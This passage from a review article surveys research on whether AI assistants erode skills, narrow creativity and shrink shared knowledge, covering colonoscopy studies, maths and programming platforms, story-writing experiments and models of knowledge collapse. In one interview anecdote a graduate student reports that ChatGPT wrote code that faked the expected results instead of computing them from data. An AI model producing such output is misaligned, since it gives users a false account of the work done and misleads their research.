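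They also controlled how long people studied, or gave them little reason to study for longer. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result does not mean widespread use of AI will raise learning, because many students use it to save time. They cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), in which the exam losses associated with AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students scored just as well. These AI users chose how long to spend, so they may have been more motivated to begin with. But the finding is consistent with the Middlebury result, where students with AI studied for as long as everyone else and learned more.

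## Do skills decline over months of real use?

Most of the randomised trials tested people within minutes, days or weeks, so they can't show what happens to someone who works with AI every day for a year. Researchers who study real clinics and classrooms can cover longer periods, but they usually can't decide who uses AI, and many other things change over the same months. The most useful field studies measure how people perform without AI.

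### Doctors who search for polyps

The best-known evidence that AI can erode experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. Because it uses image recognition and is not a language model, the study is only indirect evidence about AI assistants.

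Once the centres had the tool, they randomly chose which days to use it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were alike, about six in every 100 patients in the later group went home with adenomas that the same doctors would previously have found. The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

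The days with AI were chosen at random, but patients were not randomly assigned to come before or after the tool arrived. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall in the detection rate remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The reason for the visit was unknown for 37 per cent of patients. This could matter, because doctors find polyps much more often in patients who return for check-ups after earlier polyps or cancer.

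The doctors were also busier. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, so tiredness or haste might explain the fall in detection rates. Osmani also doubts that doctors averaging 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that detection rates may vary with the season.

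A larger study in Norway found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study recorded how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
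|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise. A small loss is possible, but one as large as the Polish study's (31 per cent after adjustment) is unlikely. The less experienced doctors' results are harder to interpret, because these doctors would normally have improved during the study, and that improvement could hide a loss.

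Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. They cite an eye-tracking study in which people moved their eyes less when AI was marking polyps. A doctor who gets used to searching less may carry the habit into days without AI, and lose it after a few weeks of working without it. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. And the Norwegian study didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, although these were too rare for the Polish study to rule out a decline.

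Two smaller pieces of evidence also point away from deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial, describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues at a single centre. After the centre introduced AI, doctors' detection rates without it did not fall, and they rose among doctors who were already good at finding adenomas. However, the research team included developers of the tool. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, but they studied only six doctors.

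### Maths students before and after ChatGPT

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest field study of learning since ChatGPT's release. It compares two types of problem that students work on in ALEKS, an online maths platform. A student can paste a word problem into an assistant and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem is much harder to give to an assistant, because the student has to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen.

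A new curriculum or a weaker year group would probably affect both types of problem. The researchers therefore measured how much more word problems had changed than graph problems:

estimated effect of AI = change on word problems − change on graph problems

They applied this to the time students spent on each problem, using 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 2.8 per cent per quarter relative to graph problems, or about 27 per cent over eleven quarters (0.972¹¹ ≈ 0.73). The fall was 31 per cent in high school and 9 per cent in middle school, and they found no change among fifth graders, who are about ten years old. Older students do more of their work unsupervised, so one would expect this pattern if AI was the cause.

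Students might spend less time on a problem because they have become more efficient. To find out, the researchers looked at the same platform's placement test, which more than 400 American colleges use to place students in maths courses. Some students take it under supervision and others alone.

| Change on word problems relative to graph problems, after ChatGPT's release | Unsupervised test | Supervised test |
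|---|---|---|
| Time taken to answer | down 12% | no detectable change |
| Odds of a correct answer | up 85% | down 25% |

Comparing supervised and unsupervised work helps to separate learning from copying. Students who had become more efficient at word problems would be faster under supervision too, but only the unsupervised students sped up. Learning would also have raised scores in both settings, but unsupervised scores rose while supervised scores fell, so the rise is much more likely to come from copying.

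A 25 per cent fall in the odds is smaller than a 25 per cent fall in correct answers. If 60 in every 100 answers had been correct before, about 53 would be correct after. The same calculation for the unsupervised test gives a rise from 60 to about 74.

The evidence that students learned less is weaker than the evidence that they copied. It rests on 6,698 supervised answers, and the confidence interval for the fall in the odds runs from 2 to 44 per cent. The researchers measured study time in different students from those who took the placement test, and nobody observed who used AI. So the study can't show that the students who copied their practice problems were the ones who later did badly.

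The opposite results in the two settings could have separate causes, though Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI explains both. Copying during the test would raise unsupervised scores whatever students had learned beforehand, but it would not explain the fall in supervised scores. Lost practice is a good candidate for that fall, especially as the Turkish school trial found a similar loss. A decline in reading could also explain it, since that would hurt word problems more than graph problems. The supervised answers go back only to mid-2020, when the pandemic was disrupting schools, so there is no ordinary period to compare them with. Four of the five authors also work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

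If AI did cause the fall in supervised scores, it probably kept students from learning the skill rather than making them lose it. The researchers compared successive groups of students, most of whom were still learning this material, and did not track whether individuals who could once solve the problems later forgot how.

### Competitive programmers

Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for signs of it in users' practice. Programmers who submit AI-written code should solve more problems at the first attempt and need fewer attempts overall. They should also make fewer quick retries after a failure, because it is hard to fix code they didn't write.

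Codeforces rates its users by their contest results. Yao compared these ratings before and after ChatGPT's release for 6,690 users who had stayed active. Most had never reached the finals of either of two international contests that ban AI, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. In this group, users whose practice looked one standard deviation more reliant on AI gained 18 fewer rating points, about 6 per cent of the average gain of 300. Among users who had reached the finals, Yao found no significant relationship.

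The relationship also depended on when people had entered their first rated contest. Among users outside the finals, it was close to zero for those who started before 2019 and strongest for those who started after GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, launched in June 2021. Among ICPC finalists from this newest group, a larger shift towards AI-style practice went with higher team scores, though this result fell just short of statistical significance.

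Yao's explanation is that some people use AI instead of practising, while others use it to practise better. Codeforces has both kinds of user, but the qualifying rounds for the two contests also ban AI, so people who have used it instead of practising are unlikely to get through. This fits the trials in which people who asked for explanations did better than people who asked for answers. It also resembles an earlier result Yao cites, in which training against computers raised chess players' ratings, since the computer replaced the opponent and players still had to do their own thinking.

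But the signs of AI use may have other causes. Users' practice did not change abruptly when ChatGPT came out, and the differences between older and newer users were largest on the problems that AI handles worst. Someone who practises on problems that are too easy would also solve most of them at the first attempt and improve slowly. The contrast between the two groups also depends on which users are included. When Yao included less active users, AI-style practice predicted smaller gains among the finalists as well.

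Even if Yao is right, these programmers did not get worse, since those with the strongest signs of AI use still gained rating points on average, though fewer than others. Ratings are also relative, so a programmer can improve and still lose points if rivals improve faster.

Yao also mentions a more direct test of what workers keep when they lose an assistant, a study of call-centre workers who used generative AI to help them answer customers (Brynjolfsson et al., 2025). When the system went down, these workers still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. Some of the improvement may have come from experience, and speed doesn't measure the quality of their answers. But if they had become dependent on the assistant, they should have slowed down a great deal.

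### Surveys and interviews

None of these studies measured people's general ability to reason. Critics making claims about it often cite a survey by Gerlich (2025). According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, people in the survey who used AI more also offloaded more mental work and had lower critical-thinking scores, some of which were self-reported. Because the survey was taken at a single moment, it can't show whether AI use or weaker critical thinking came first, and age or education could affect both.

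A better survey would question the same people at least twice. If AI use harms critical thinking, heavy users should decline more than light users who started with the same scores. If weak critical thinking leads people to use AI more, people with low scores should increase their use more than others do. The results could still be misleading if something else changed between surveys, such as people moving to jobs that required more AI use and less independent thought.

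*If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 36 graduate students at an American university, all but one of whom used language models. Twenty talked about their thinking or skills weakening, and 28 about relying on the models too much.

One doctoral student had ChatGPT write so much of their statistical code that they forgot how to set up a data frame, the basic table in the programming language R. They realised this only when ChatGPT failed. After two hours of fruitless prompting, they learned what they needed from documentation and videos in half an hour. Soon afterwards, they found that ChatGPT had written code that made up the expected results instead of calculating them from the data. The student now uses ChatGPT only as a last resort.

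This is a clearer case of deskilling than anything in the platform data, because the student remembered having the skill and losing it. It also suggests that some losses are easy to reverse, as the theory of storage strength predicts. But it is one person's recollection, and nobody tested the student before or after. It is also hard to tell from the whole group's reports how common such losses are. Sixteen of the 21 native English speakers said their abilities had weakened, compared with four of the 15 others. The two groups may have differed in how they used AI, or just in what they worried about.

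Thirty-five of the 36 students kept some tasks or information away from AI, for instance by doing their own critical thinking or withholding personal data. One student whose first language wasn't English used AI less for language help as their English improved, while others felt that relying on it had made their English worse.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 70 per cent of American nurses and 77 per cent of physicians said they were concerned about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Many of those who are concerned may not have lost any skills.

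### The stock-formation gap

No study has yet followed people through several years of using assistants and then tested their general reasoning without one. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so even a study that began that day could cover only four years. It is therefore still unknown whether years of use weaken general reasoning.

Time will not solve the problem by itself, because the largest sources of data don't show whether people could do the work they do with AI alone. Fan calls this the stock-formation gap. "Stock" is the skill people already have and use, and "formation" is building new skill. AI companies' records of millions of conversations come largely from skilled work, and they show only what people ask for and what they get. Experiments do test people alone, but most have no more than about a thousand participants and last a few hours or weeks.

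A company's records can therefore look encouraging while its users learn nothing. No one has shown that differences between students' conversations with an assistant reliably predict what they can do later, though a student who works through an explanation may have a different conversation from one who copies the answer. Anthropic classed nearly half of 574,740 student conversations with Claude as "direct", meaning that the student gave an instruction and took the result with little discussion. Fan points out that these labels can't establish whether the students learned.

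To close the gap, Fan proposes linking students' conversations with AI to tests of what they can do without it. Students would agree to share their ordinary coursework conversations and would take a test at the start. Researchers would record which topics each student discussed with the assistant, and who did the planning, writing, checking and correcting. Later, the students would take supervised tests on the same topics, some straight away and some after a delay, including unfamiliar kinds of problems.

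The tests would have to match the coursework closely. Fan analysed existing data on 181 university students, who scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams. But the exams also had different questions and higher stakes, so the gap could not be attributed to AI.

Such a study would also have to be large. Fan suggests planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, which are smaller than those in most of the trials. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of size *d* between two equal groups, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

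*n* ≈ 16 ÷ *d*²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 takes 400 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.1 takes 1,600. Fan expects to need thousands of students in all, partly because classmates tend to be similar and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated people.

Linking conversations to test results would still not show that AI use caused the results, because students would choose how to use the assistant. Fan therefore proposes a second part that randomly assigns students to an assistant that gives answers, hints, feedback on their attempts, or only an assessment of them. If students who hand over most of the work do worse later, and students assigned the answer-giving version also do worse, AI is a much more likely cause than differences in motivation. Fan would also follow students from one course to the next to see whether any losses grow or fade.

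Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Long-term Measurements* that participants in long experiments drop out, that people may behave differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations, and that volunteers may not be typical. The controlled studies the paper describes lasted three to twelve weeks and mostly measured loneliness, attachment and other social effects rather than skill.

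Fan's study would mainly show whether students fail to form skills. Researchers could adapt the Norwegian design to find out whether experienced workers, such as lawyers or programmers, lose skills when they use language models. They would test people before the workers start using an assistant, and again without it after a year. They would also need a comparison group that kept working without AI, which the Norwegian study lacked.

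## Does working with AI narrow imagination?

Working with an assistant could make each person's work less original, make different people's work more alike (which researchers call homogenisation), or leave people less inventive when they later work alone. Any of these can happen without the others. If an assistant gives a thousand crime writers the same clever twist, each novel may be more original than its author could have managed unaided, but the novels will be more alike and readers will soon tire of the twist.

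### What the tests measure

Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, describe the usual tests of creativity. In the alternate uses task, people list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. In the consequences task, they imagine what would follow from an unlikely event, such as people becoming able to fly. Other studies ask for short stories or business ideas. Human raters or computer programs score the answers for originality or for overall creativity, which usually means both new and useful.

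Most people mean more by imagination than these studies measure. A novelist may develop a character over three years, and a child may invent a game that nobody asked for. Participants rarely choose what to make and have only minutes to make it, so they can't drop a bad idea and return to it a month later. The tests resemble a brainstorming meeting, so their results probably apply more to naming a product than to writing a novel.

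### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups. One group worked alone, one could request a single three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and one could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI.

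Stories by writers who could request five ideas from an AI scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty than unassisted stories. They also scored 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness, meaning how well they suited the audience and how publishable they were. Nearly all the improvement came from writers who had done badly on a short test of verbal creativity. With five ideas available, they caught up with the most creative writers, who gained almost nothing.

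To find out whether the stories had become more alike, Doshi and Hauser used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Researchers usually compare two vectors, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

To get *a* · *b*, you multiply each number in one vector by the matching number in the other and add up the results. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Here is an invented example with only three numbers per sentence.

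| Sentence | Time | Water | Theft | Similarity to the first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time is a river | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Time is a stream | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Time is a pickpocket | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.69 |

The river and pickpocket sentences express quite different ideas, but their similarity score is still 9 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.69 because both are about time. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, without readable labels, but work the same way. Texts that answer the same request will score as fairly similar whatever ideas they contain, so a similarity score means little without another score to compare it with.

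Doshi and Hauser compared AI-assisted stories with unassisted ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI idea made a story 0.87 points more similar to the average of the others in its group, and access to five made it 0.72 points more similar. The unassisted stories' scores spanned 8.1 points, so each increase was about a tenth of that range. The assisted stories were also about 5 per cent closer to the AI's ideas than the unassisted ones were, which suggests that writers converged because they stayed near the ideas they were given.

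### What later experiments found

Holzner and colleagues pooled 28 studies and found that people working with AI were 0.27 standard deviations more creative than people working alone. The confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.53, so the true gain could be close to zero. Laypeople gained most, while academics and business people showed no clear gain.

AI doesn't generally seem to make each person's work less original, but there are exceptions. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes an experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues in which people sketched designs with the image generator Midjourney, with Google Image Search or with no help. The Midjourney users produced the least original and least varied designs, and often copied features of the generated images. Psychologists call this design fixation, and it happened long before AI when designers saw an example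 first.

The evidence that AI makes people's work more alike is stronger, though estimates of the size of the effect differ. Holzner and colleagues found that AI reduced the variety of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, but they had only six results from four studies, and leaving out one extreme result cut the estimate to 0.66. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) used 61 results from 19 studies, so its estimate is the better guide. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026) reports that estimate as 0.33. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a typical AI-assisted text would be more similar to the others in its group than about 63 per cent of unassisted texts are to theirs.

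The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in open-ended tasks, such as finding uses for a paperclip. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small loss of variety in essays and artworks published after AI tools became common. They call that finding tentative because few studies have examined the question.

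Most of these experiments gave people little reason to be original. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, suspected that people with more at stake would do more to stand out. In two trials, 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera, with or without an AI assistant. Half could win a bonus for originality, and the other half for technical quality.

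The assistant's first full drafts were very similar, and many of the stories opened with "I woke up". People changed these drafts a great deal, and the drafts were on average 43 per cent more similar to one another than the finished texts were. But on 19 of 28 comparisons, the finished texts were still more alike than texts by people working alone. In the stories, this difference was almost gone when measured by wording, but it remained when measured by vectors, which reflect meaning and style. People seem to have changed the assistant's phrases more than its plots.

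Paying for originality made the AI-assisted pitches clearly more varied but modestly lowered their technical quality. It had no statistically significant effect on the stories, where the groups were half the size. Even with the bonus, AI users produced less varied work than people writing alone.

### Why models repeat themselves and each other

Language models predict likely words, so they start out favouring common ideas. Further training, called post-training, can strengthen this preference. Suppose 40 per cent of the metaphors for time in a model's training text involve rivers. A model that reproduced those proportions would use a river metaphor 40 per cent of the time. Developers then train it on people's ratings of its answers. If raters slightly prefer the river because it is familiar, training can push its share far above 40 per cent, and the rare metaphors almost disappear. *Seeing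 the Hivemind* (2026) credits Zhang and colleagues with this explanation. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, report that research most consistently identifies post-training as the main cause of uniform output. They add that some narrowing is deliberate, since developers want fewer false and abusive answers.

Models from different companies also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between pairs of different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe an iPhone case, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies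 may share training data or train on text from other models, but could not establish the cause.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of this work with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. It tested metaphors about 12 topics and found almost the same figure, an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model. Of 750 answers about time, 80.5 per cent mentioned a river.

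Schaeffer and colleagues dispute what the figure means. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that gave different ideas, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of pairs passed 0.8. Much of the apparent repetition therefore comes from answering the same question. Some of it is real, because answers in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics, so the river example overstates the problem.

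Neither team measured how often people would choose a river, one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

Dolan reports that Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. A typical chatbot did at least as well as the average person on most of the tests, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) also reports that ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 varied less than human ideas in all five of its datasets. The gap ranged from 0.38 to 5.54 standard deviations, so it depends heavily on the task and the model.

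### Creativity after the assistant is gone

In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) tested whether help from AI affects how inventive people are afterwards. In their first experiment, 460 people listed creative uses for three objects. Some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, some saw seven general strategies for finding ideas, and some had no help. After playing the computer game Snake for a minute, everyone listed uses for a new object without help.

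People who had seen AI ideas did about as well on this last object as people who had never had help. Their ideas hadn't been noticeably more alike while the AI was helping them, perhaps because many ignored its suggestions. But on the last object, people who had seen the strategies came up with ideas that were less original and more alike than the unassisted group's.

A second experiment, with 640 people, tested convergent thinking, the ability to find the one answer that fits. Participants looked for a word that linked three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". The AI guided some of them towards answers without revealing the answers. When these participants later worked alone, their success rate was about 11 percentage points lower than that of people who had never had help.

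These results complicate the finding from studies of learning that hints are safer than answers. People who were shown the strategies spent time reading them and listed fewer ideas during practice, so they may have had less experience coming up with their own. They also had only a few minutes to learn the strategies, and the tests came too soon afterwards to show whether the loss lasts.

*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports that people who used ChatGPT for creative tasks were more creative while using it. Thirty days later, working alone, they were about as creative as a control group that had never had this help, but their ideas were still more alike. The paper describes the loss of their earlier advantage as a decline in creative ability, which is misleading because they had only lost the extra help.

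The lasting similarity is more worrying. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of it in the studies they pooled, although only a few of those had tested people afterwards. ChatGPT may have changed how people search for ideas, or people may have remembered the kinds of uses it suggested and repeated them when given the same type of task. Testing them on an unrelated creative task would help distinguish these explanations.

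### AI wording in human writing and speech

AI has left clear traces in professional writing. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak and colleagues (2025) looked for words that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's release, such as "delves". They estimated from the size of these increases that people had used language models on at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. This is mostly evidence that scientists pasted in or lightly edited AI text, and we can learn little from it about how they write unaided.

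Speech is a better test than writing because people usually produce it themselves. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura and colleagues (2024) analysed about 280,000 academic talks on YouTube and found that speakers used words typical of ChatGPT more often after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT had drafted, and others may have picked up the words from colleagues. In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Grimmett describes an opinion paper by researchers at the University of Southern California who fear that chatbots are standardising thought as well as language. A few borrowed words are weak evidence that thought is being standardised, since someone who says "delve" more often may have the same thoughts as before.

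Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* that AI makes wording more varied but the underlying ideas more alike. They tested this by comparing personal statements from 372,793 American college applicants before and after ChatGPT's release. If they are right, checks on vocabulary will miss the more important change, which is in the ideas. But differences over time could also reflect other events, such as the US Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions, which changed what many applicants had reason to write about.

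### Can people get the variety back?

The easiest remedy is to ask for something unusual. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to avoid clichés or to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the answers became more varied on most measures. The most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent with the most effective wordings. But the effective number of different ideas (a count that gives rare ideas less weight) rose only from 3.3 to 4.0 per topic, and that rise could easily be due to chance. Wenger and Kenett also found that telling chatbots to be bold did little to make them differ from one another, according to PsyPost, and that making their word choices more random soon produced gibberish.

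Giving the model different characters to play may work better, because the requests then differ. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* added 300 story plots from 10 AI personas to Doshi and Hauser's experiment and concluded that varied personas can reduce the convergence. Ordinary users would benefit only if an assistant used different personas with different people, since people who type the same prompt may still get similar answers.

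Using several models seems to help a little. In Jiang and colleagues' figures, answers from different models were usually less alike than answers from the same model. Models trained for a particular subject may help more. Peter and colleagues found that a model specialised in climate questions helped preserve a broader range of proposed solutions.

Many writers prefer to start alone and bring in the assistant later. Everyone in Jo and Raghavan's story trial had up to five minutes to plan before the assistant became available, and the AI-assisted stories still came out more alike. The planning may have helped, but the trial had no group that skipped it for comparison. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely varied when the human contributes, so there is little evidence on whether starting alone helps.

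There is better evidence for rewriting the assistant's text. In the story trial, people who kept little of it produced stories about as varied as those of people working alone. But they chose how much to keep, so the result may partly reflect that they were more independent writers to begin with. Extra effort on prompts helped less, since people rewarded for originality spent up to 50 per cent longer writing them without a matching gain in variety. Experience with AI didn't help either, since people who had used it more tended to keep more of its text.

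Defenders of AI can also reply that it lets people make things they couldn't make before. The results for weaker writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment and for laypeople in Holzner and colleagues' meta-analysis support this. Average similarity doesn't measure this benefit. Suppose 100 people write stories without AI and use 60 different plots. With AI, 1,000 people write stories and use 120 plots. The second collection is more repetitive, but it contains twice as many plots. The trials could not detect such a gain because they compared groups of fixed size, and everyone in them wrote something.

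Readers would benefit only if they could find the unusual stories among the repetitive ones. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but stories become less varied when everyone uses it. Writers' own incentives may limit this narrowing, because a plot that thousands of others have used is worth less to a publisher. Jo and Raghavan's experiment with camera pitches suggests that people respond to such incentives, though even with a bonus of a few dollars, their pitches were less varied than those people wrote without AI.

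## Could a society's shared knowledge shrink as its members rely on AI?

A programmer who spends an afternoon tracking down an obscure bug may post the solution online, where thousands of others can find it. If an AI assistant fixes the bug in a minute, the programmer is better off, but nobody else learns the solution. Shared knowledge could therefore shrink even while everyone gets better answers. Researchers use the term "knowledge collapse" for a lasting shrinkage of the knowledge a community holds and uses. Two theoretical models show how reliance on AI could cause it, one because people neglect rare knowledge and the other because they have less reason to learn.

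### Cheap knowledge from the middle

Language models favour common facts as well as common ideas. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, had two small language models each list 20 languages, 100 times. Italian appeared 508 times and sign languages once, although slightly more people use sign languages (72 million) than speak Italian (68 million).

Peterson then simulated a community that relies on this kind of source. A bell-shaped curve represents everything there is to know about a subject, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, 25 people decide whether to look for new knowledge, and how. They can pay full price for a sample from anywhere on the curve, like doing research in an archive, or pay less for an AI sample from the middle, like reading a summary. AI samples fall within three-quarters of a standard deviation of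 the average, so they miss roughly two-fifths of the curve. A second curve, based on the 100 most recent samples, represents what the public knows.

People earn more when their sample brings the public curve closer to the true one. This gives the community a chance to correct itself, because rare knowledge becomes more valuable when others neglect it. But people have only the results of earlier rounds to estimate what each kind of sample is worth.

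Peterson measures how far public knowledge is from the truth with the Hellinger distance:

*H* = √( ½ ∫ (√*p*(*x*) − √*q*(*x*))² d*x* )

Here *p* is the true curve and *q* is the public one. The distance is 0 when the curves are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. After nine generations, it was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20 per cent cheaper and 0.40 when they were half the price. Peterson's headline result is that a 20 per cent discount leaves public knowledge 2.3 times further from the truth. (For half-price AI the paper gives 3.2 times, but 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09.)

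The result depends heavily on how much the AI leaves out. When its samples cover two standard deviations either side of the average, or about 95 per cent of a bell curve, the harm is minimal. People who update their estimates faster also lose less, because they notice sooner that rare knowledge has become valuable. The loss keeps growing only because of the assumption that each new generation takes what the public already knows to be all there is, and searches within those limits. Without this assumption, the tails of the curve, where rare knowledge lies, get thinner and then stay as they are.

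### Public knowledge as a by-product

In Peterson's simulation, AI does harm because its samples are biased towards the middle. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use a model to show that unbiased and highly accurate advice could do harm too. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, from context-specific knowledge, such as when a particular investor will need the money. Each kind makes the other more valuable. In the main version of the model, context-specific knowledge is worth nothing without some general knowledge.

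When people make an effort to learn, they gain insight into their own situation and, as a by-product, add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. Only the private insight motivates them, because one person's contribution to the common stock is too small to make any difference to that person. AI advice about their situation replaces this private insight. They sensibly put in less effort, and the common stock gets less from them. The stock needs constant topping up because the world changes and old knowledge goes out of date:

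next *X* = 1 ÷ (Σ² + 1 ÷ (*X* + *λIe*))

*X* is how precisely the community knows the general facts, *e* is each person's effort, *I* is the number of people who pool what they learn, *λ* is how much public knowledge a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how fast the world changes.

Whether knowledge can collapse depends on effort elasticity, which is how sharply people cut their learning effort as better AI advice reduces the reward for learning. Acemoglu and colleagues define it so that an elasticity of 4 means a 1 per cent fall in the reward cuts effort by about 4 per cent. They find that 4 is the critical value because of what happens when little general knowledge is left. If the stock then halves, keeping it at its new level takes only a quarter as much effort as before. But people also try less, because effort is less rewarding when there is less general knowledge. With an elasticity of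 2, their effort halves, which is still more than the quarter needed, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to an eighth, and the stock keeps shrinking.

When the elasticity is below 4, the community always returns to a single positive level of knowledge, which is lower when AI is more accurate. When the elasticity is above 4, there are two stable steady states (levels that sustain themselves from one period to the next), one with plenty of knowledge and one with none, and a tipping point between them. As AI gets more accurate, the high level falls and the tipping point rises until they meet. Beyond that accuracy, general knowledge eventually disappears, however much there was at the start.

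### A toy version

A much simpler model, which is only an illustration and not Acemoglu and colleagues' own, behaves in a similar way. Let *G* be shared knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *a* be the accuracy of AI advice. In each period, the community loses a fraction *d* of its knowledge and gains *d* times its effort:

next *G* = (1 − *d*)*G* + *d* × effort

effort = (1 − *a*) × *G*² ÷ (*G*² + 0.09)

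People put in more effort when there is more shared knowledge to build on, and less when AI is more accurate. Shared knowledge holds steady when effort equals *G*, so *d* affects only how fast it changes. Suppose that people can work out half of what they need to know about their own situation, and that AI supplies a further share *a*. Decisions need both this knowledge and shared knowledge, so their quality is *G* × (0.5 + *a*).

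| AI accuracy (*a*) | Tipping point | High steady state | Quality of decisions there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.135 | 0.665 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Above 0.4 | none | none | 0 |

Knowledge that starts above the tipping point moves to the high steady state, and knowledge that starts below it falls to zero. At an accuracy of 0.4, the tipping point and the high steady state merge, and at higher accuracies zero is the only steady state.

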